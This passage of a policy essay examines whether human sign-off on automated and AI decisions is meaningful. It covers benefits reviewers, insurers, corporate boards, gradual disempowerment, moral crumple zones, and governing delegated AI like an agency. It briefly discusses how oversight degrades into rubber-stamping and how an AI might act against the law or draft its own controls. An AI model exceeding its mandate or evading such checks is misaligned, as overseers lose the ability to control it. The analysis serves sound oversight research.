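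| Machine's mistakes | What the reviewer does | Mistakes corrected | Right answers overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Reads carefully | 180 | 20 | 2% | 40 |
| 200 | Rejects 200 at random | 4 | 196 | 2% | 392 |
| 200 | Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| 10 | Reads carefully | 9 | 20 | 0.3% | 21 |
| 10 | Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

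The careful reader and the one who rejects files at random have the same override rate, but the careful reader removes most of the mistakes while the random one nearly doubles them. With the more accurate machine, even the careful reader does harm, because she catches nine of its ten mistakes but adds 20 of her own. At her level of skill, review stops being useful once the machine makes fewer than about one mistake in 440 decisions.

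This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. That is reasonable for a miscalculated benefit, but less so for a decision about whether to forgive a late payment. A reviewer who makes an exception out of compassion may be applying a standard that the machine lacks, and her exception should not count as an added error.

Human reviewers also overrule good advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies of American judges who often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. This led to more detention, and some judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges were exercising their own judgment, so a high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good either.

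The Dutch data protection authority recommends planting test cases, which would distinguish between the possibilities. If a benefits office plants 20 files with known mistakes and the reviewer generally catches half of such mistakes, the chance that she would miss all 20 is about one in a million, so a score of zero would be very strong evidence that she isn't reading the files. The office also has to include files it knows are right, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. It must keep the planted files from affecting real people, and the mistakes have to resemble the ones the machine makes, such as a payslip invented by a language model rather than a misspelt name.

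The Dutch authority also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the machine's answer. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the machine on 85% of 500 files that she decides this way, and on 99% of 500 similar files where she sees the answer first. The gap of 14 percentage points estimates how much the machine's answer changes her decisions. To learn whether the change is for the better, the office would need to find out who was right, perhaps by giving the disputed files to a panel. Green also reports evidence that making a preliminary decision can improve how people use an algorithm's advice, so deciding first could be a good way to work as well as a test.

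Appeals are a poorer check because most people never appeal. If only 5% of patients challenge a denial, the insurer learns very little about the other 95%.

### The cost of reading every file

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day and allows six minutes for a human to review each one. The reviews take 1,000 hours, so the organisation needs 125 reviewers working eight-hour days. At Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per review, one reviewer could finish them all in about 3.3 hours.

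If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, the six-minute review adds $5 to each decision. That is trivial for a mortgage but may exceed the profit on a small online purchase. The review also makes up a growing share of the cost of each decision, because the machine keeps getting cheaper while the reviewer's wages do not fall.

The organisation could have people read a sample instead. Reviewing one file in 20 would take six or seven reviewers a total of 50 hours a day. A sample is enough to estimate how often the machine is wrong and to notice when it gets worse, but it doesn't help the people whose files are among the 9,500 left unread.

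Testing reviewers with planted errors takes little extra time. Adding 100 test files to a workload of 10,000 decisions a day would take ten hours, an increase of 1%. An organisation that already employs 125 reviewers for that workload therefore has little excuse for not knowing whether they read the files. An organisation with only one reviewer needs no test, because one person cannot read 10,000 files in a day.

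### Green's alternative

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches are flawed because people generally cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them, and because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm.

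Some of Green's evidence comes from policing. Officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a false match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, but the chief's department had chosen the system. He thinks human oversight often works like this, with frontline staff taking the blame for decisions made above them.

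He also finds a contradiction in an American case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He argues that judges have no reason to look at a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, their discretion doesn't remove the worry about its errors.

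Green similarly objects to demanding more overrides, arguing that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that staff must frequently overrule it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is sensible advice for a tool that is often wrong, but it helps little with one that is usually right and occasionally makes a serious mistake. The Allegheny tool was useful despite its fault, and staff limited the damage until someone found the cause.

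Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. The more the decision depends on individual circumstances, and the less reliable the algorithm, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If the agency proposes human review, it would have to show by experiment that people can carry out that review, testing first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

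Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping, given the Allegheny results, which he mentions as an exception. But his proposal does not depend on that claim. Under his test, Allegheny County could have kept its reviewers by showing that they caught errors, while an agency with a system like Cigna's would have had no such evidence. Test results would be hard to keep current, because agencies now use general-purpose language models for many different tasks and suppliers replace the models every few months. A careful experiment with one version could be out of date before the council voted on it. An agency would probably need to repeat a smaller test, such as one with planted errors, after every major update.

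### Boards and ministers

None of these studies observed a company board or a minister, so applying their results to either takes some guesswork. Researchers have begun to test people with more specialised training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. But a cadet's choices in an experiment are still very different from a board's decision to spend $800 million.

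Boards mostly avoid the workload problem. A board that considers 30 acquisitions over several years has time to spend 20 hours on each. Directors who do not read the AI's report therefore cannot blame the volume of cases, as Cigna's doctors might.

Ministers and agency heads do both kinds of work. A minister may spend weeks on one major policy and also sign hundreds of routine decisions. The agency head who signed 600 grant cancellations in an afternoon had about 24 seconds for each, assuming a four-hour afternoon. Spending six minutes on each would have taken 60 hours. The evidence from insurers and benefits offices probably applies well to decisions like these.

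De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automation when they were accountable for the result, and more when the task was complex or they were short of time. A board is publicly accountable for a large acquisition, which may make it rely less on a machine, but the decision is also complex and often urgent, which may make it rely more.

Directors may be less able than the hotline staff to catch the machine's mistakes. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the county's records, but a director learns about an acquisition mainly from management's papers, and a minister depends heavily on briefings from officials. If the same AI system recommends the deal and writes the papers, the directors have nothing independent to compare its advice with, and could miss a mistake even if they spent all 20 hours reading.

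It is also much harder to tell whether a board reviews an AI's advice well. Suppose the AI makes a bad recommendation one time in 20. Over 30 acquisitions, there is about a 21% chance that it makes none, and then even a perfect board would have no reason to overrule it. The results of each deal take years to arrive and depend on much besides the quality of the advice. A company couldn't test the directors with a fake $800 million acquisition without them finding out, although it could give them a realistic exercise with errors in it.

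A more practical approach is to have each director write down the highest price they would pay and the main reason not to buy before they see the AI's valuation. This would take perhaps an hour once they had read the underlying accounts. Thirty such notes would be too few to prove that the directors' judgment was better than the AI's, but a director who could not write one would learn before the vote that they had not formed their own view.

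## Will these rules slow the transfer of executive judgment to AI?

The rules will probably slow the transfer a good deal where a law names the human who must decide, lists what that person must consider, and lets a regulator see the logs. They will probably slow it much less in boardrooms, where directors can adopt an AI's reasoning without any change visible to outsiders. No study seems to have measured the effect directly. People who disagree about it mostly disagree about which earlier technologies and institutions AI resembles.

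### A brake on adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the best-known argument for expecting slow change. It distinguishes the invention of better AI methods from the development of products, and both from adoption, when people change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so rapid progress in AI methods need not quickly change how organisations run. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because they first had to redesign their factories and reorganise the work.

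Caution adds to the delay when mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex sepsis-detection tool from the health software company Epic missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked accurate in testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

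Rules requiring a human decision could slow the transfer in two ways. They give the person deciding a personal reason to say no, since a director or doctor who approves a bad recommendation can't pass the blame to the software. They also limit the number of decisions to what people have time to study. Suppose an AI system can find and prepare 40 acquisitions a year, but a board can properly study only six. If the directors take their duty seriously, the company makes at most six acquisitions, however good the AI becomes. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the same limit in the legal system, where judges need time to resolve cases and lawyers need time to understand contracts.

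But Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the limit lasts only as long as people insist on it. American debt-collection suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made them cheap to file. Some courts responded to the volume by leaving cases to assistants, and others ran "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar concession. If a human has to approve every AI action, they expect that in most cases either the human will become a rubber stamp or the organisation will lose out to a less safe competitor. They put more trust in audits, monitoring and systems that stop automatically when something goes wrong. So although their essay is good support for the prediction that organisations will adopt AI slowly, it is weak support for requiring a signature on each decision.

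The comparison with electricity also fits executives poorly. Owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but a director can switch in one evening from reading the board papers herself to relying on a chatbot. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the more general claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

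Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. They said this in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with three forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of technology companies or government decision-making, but they did not predict that anyone would follow this advice.

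In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They still expect workflows and regulation to slow AI's effect on jobs.

### Keeping the signature while losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect humans to lose influence without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

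Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on how people apply the law. They write that however rigid a law's wording, its application is "filtered through human discretion and judgment". A benefits clerk can overlook a form that arrived a day late, and a soldier can refuse an order. They think this discretion keeps institutions at least somewhat tied to human values, and that AI could weaken that tie. In one future they describe, humans remain only "nominally" sovereign, because politicians still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

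They still list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the measures that could help, and think such measures could be important steps towards something better, though they expect them to be mostly stopgaps. They worry that the more valuable an AI's decisions become, the more a company gains by letting the AI decide "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that hold back may also fall behind those that don't.

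*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) suggests why an organisation might benefit from a human signature that no longer influences decisions. When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The operator protects the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from a tank, which misled them. Early press coverage nevertheless blamed human error.

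In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Legal rules can make a human responsible for an automated system's failures. Slate (2016) pointed out that American aviation regulations hold pilots responsible for a flight even while software is flying the plane. Elish adds that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Anything that goes wrong after that can then only be counted as the pilot's failure.

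Elish studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had traced the fault before the story became public.

Her idea fits junior reviewers better than boards. A bank employee who confirms a loan refusal every ten seconds would be an easy person to blame for a discriminatory model. Directors usually chose to use the AI, and in Delaware they are unlikely to pay damages for approving its mistaken decisions without reading them.

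The same evidence can also support the view that the rules do slow the transfer. People who expect blame have a reason to question an AI's recommendations and reject them, provided they have the information to do it well, as the staff of the Allegheny child-abuse hotline did. The legal power to refuse also survives years of disuse, so a board that has followed its AI through 30 deals can still drop it immediately after a scandal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, though that assumption has held up so far.

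The power to reject an AI's decision is less useful once nobody can do the work without the AI. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Two of its three pilots had significant flying experience only in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish reports that lost skills may have been a main reason the crew failed to recover from a stall. Similarly, the board of a company that has dismissed its analysts could still reject an AI's valuation but could have nobody to produce another.

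### Governing an AI like a government agency

Lawmakers could also accept that humans will make fewer decisions, and focus instead on controlling the power delegated to AI. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law for ways to do this. Congress gives power to agencies that know far more about their subjects than it does and that may drift from their original purpose. Anyone who delegates to an advanced AI has the same two problems.

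Caputo's examples come from AI governance. In one, an AI proposes the thresholds at which a new model needs full safety tests. A board could adapt the same tools to acquisitions. One of them is *hard-look review*, the usual name for the scrutiny that judges apply under *State Farm*.

| Tool from administrative law | Caputo's version for AI | How a board might apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Delegate for specific, limited purposes, with clear guidance | The AI may buy suppliers for up to $20 million each to secure parts for existing products |
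| Limits on what Congress can delegate | Keep some choices for humans, or for AI under close human direction | Only the directors may close a factory or sell a division |
| Duty to give reasons | Require the AI's true reasons and use technical tools to check them | The AI files its evidence and the offers it rejected before it buys |
| Hard-look review | Check the process even when the reviewer cannot judge the answer | Outside reviewers examine a sample of purchases every quarter |
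| Public comment | Make the AI consider human objections and answer them | Managers and employees can object before a purchase goes ahead |

Under this arrangement, the directors would decide what the AI was for, what it could not do and when to stop it, but none of them would consider a particular $15 million purchase. This might give them more control over the company than formally approving every purchase without reading about it. Similarly, Congress still governs even though it lets the Food and Drug Administration decide which medicines are safe enough to sell.

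Desai (2026) offers a practical reason for optimism, arguing that ordinary software engineering can in some ways restrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than the law restrains a human one. An employee who may spend only $20 million can break the rule and risk dismissal, but if an AI tries to spend more, the company's payment system can block the payment.

Kolt (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that the usual ways of controlling agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may fail when AI agents make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Administrative law relies on a manageable number of decisions. American agencies have typically issued around 3,000 final rules a year, and the most important ones usually affect someone with enough money to sue. An AI that made 3,000 purchases a day would escape that kind of scrutiny unless other AI systems reviewed its purchases,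 and someone would then have to check those systems.

There is also a basis for trusting human agents that software lacks. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that fiduciary duties and accountability let people rely on agents they cannot watch closely.

Rubber-stamping could also return at a higher level. A board that approves purchases unread could have the AI draft its own mandate, list of forbidden actions and quarterly review, then sign those unread too. Caputo, who calls the analysis preliminary, suggests keeping humans at some of these points. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject a proposed safety threshold, and people would sign off on very large shifts in resources. This needs far fewer human decisions than a rule that somebody must approve everything, but it depends heavily on people actually considering the few they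 make.

### Competition between companies

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators can stop companies from competing this way. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies once competed by cutting back on safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe its better safety record was part of the reason.

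Whether these rules slow the transfer of judgment to AI probably depends on who bears the consequences of a bad decision, and how soon. A self-driving car crash is visible at once, and a regulator can revoke the company's licence within weeks. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses only a little interest, and an acquisition may take five years to look like a mistake. In the latter two cases, companies have much less reason to pay for careful review unless a law requires it.

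### Competition between states

Governments compete too, and American states have long done so through company law. Under the *internal affairs doctrine*, courts generally decide disputes about a company's directors under the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever it does business. A company with all its factories in Ohio can therefore choose Delaware's rules by filing some papers and paying a fee.

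New Jersey was the first state to make a lot of money from attracting incorporations. From the late 1880s it let companies own shares in other companies, which most states restricted, and many of the largest businesses incorporated there. Delaware copied New Jersey's approach in 1899. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed strict laws against monopolies, and companies began incorporating in Delaware instead. They did not come back when New Jersey repealed most of those laws a few years later. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis described the competition between states as a race "not of diligence, but of laxity".

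William Cary, a former SEC chairman, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders, and scholars still disagree about whether he was right. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose law let managers exploit them, which gave states a reason to offer good rules. Winter's argument is less reassuring about AI, because a careless decision may harm customers or employees, and their losses need not lower the share price.

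Delaware has repeatedly changed its law soon after a ruling that companies disliked. It did so within 18 months of *Van Gorkom* and within five months of *Moelis*. In 2025, after Tesla had moved to Texas and other companies had left or threatened to, it passed the amendments on controlling stockholders and access to documents. The draft bill for AI-run companies fits this pattern.

States do not always follow each other. Curl and colleagues describe how Arizona and Utah both relaxed their restrictions on who may own a law firm. Arizona resisted pressure to limit its programme, and the number of authorised firms grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah raised its requirements, and the number of authorised firms there fell from 39 to 11.

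Competition between states to attract incorporations could weaken only some of the rules on human decisions. If one state let ordinary corporations elect AI directors, companies across the country could incorporate there. Federal law would still require a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports. Wealthy families can often choose which state's law governs a trust, and Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that let trusts last forever.

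By contrast, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by incorporating in Delaware, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and a federal agency cannot move to another jurisdiction. Governments can weaken these rules only by rewriting them, as Britain has done and as the EU is considering for Article 22.

### Insurers, courts and voters

Insurers pay much of what directors would otherwise owe, so they could enforce a standard that courts do not. An insurer might charge more unless a company could show that its directors had studied the AI's recommendations. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley instead drafted a clause for its directors' and fiduciary liability policies that would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. The clause would make boards nervous about AI but give them no particular reason to read the AI's reports, since it would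 apply to careful and careless boards alike.

The rules could also weaken if directors could not insure themselves against claims about AI, because they might well ask for the kind of protection that Delaware gave directors after *Van Gorkom*.

Courts have acted mainly where a decision harmed identifiable people. In the humanities-grants case, the judge held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications, and the Amsterdam court required evidence that Uber's reviewers had influenced the company's decisions. No court seems to have set aside a board's decision because the directors approved an AI's output without reading it.

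Voters may push for stricter rules. According to HumanXAI (2026), Gallup found that 80% of American adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slows development. The finding is weak evidence of whether they care who decides on a company's acquisitions. Voters are more likely to notice an AI that denies someone medical treatment or fires a driver, and lawmakers in California and the EU have already required a human to make those decisions.

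The documented changes point in different directions. Britain has relaxed its general limits on automated decisions, while California and the EU have added specific ones. Delaware's AI company and Ohio's ban on AI directors are still proposals. The claims that competition will leave the rules with little effect and that slow institutions will protect human judgment for decades are both forecasts.

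### What would count as evidence

If a court undid a large acquisition because the logs showed that no director had opened the AI's report, that would be good evidence that the rules slow the transfer of judgment to AI. The evidence would be stronger if other boards then spent more time on their decisions. If they only bought software that opened the files and drafted questions for the minutes, the ruling would support the view that the rules preserve only a human's formal approval.

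Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. This is the right measure, but the data would be hard to collect because board minutes record a human vote whether or not an AI primarily made the decision. The number of decisions is easier to count. If a board that used to approve six acquisitions a year starts approving 40, with the same directors and the same number of meetings, human review has probably stopped limiting the company. A board that still approves six could also be following the AI every time, so this test can show that human review has stopped working more easily than it can confirm that it still works.

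Insurers' prices would be informative because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk. Discounts for companies whose directors estimate a deal's value before seeing the AI's figure would suggest that human judgment reduces losses. If insurers instead gave discounts for spending limits and outside audits, and ignored what the directors had read, that would support governing the AI like an agency.

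After a serious failure, Elish would expect the employee who approved the output to lose his job and the executives who bought the system to keep theirs. The opposite result would suggest that the law can hold the people with real control responsible.

Delaware's proposed trial could provide the most direct evidence on whether mandates, capital requirements and supervision can control an AI that runs a business. Regulators could compare the AI companies' debts, lawsuits and rule-breaking with those of similar businesses run by people, though the public would not see the records participants filed.
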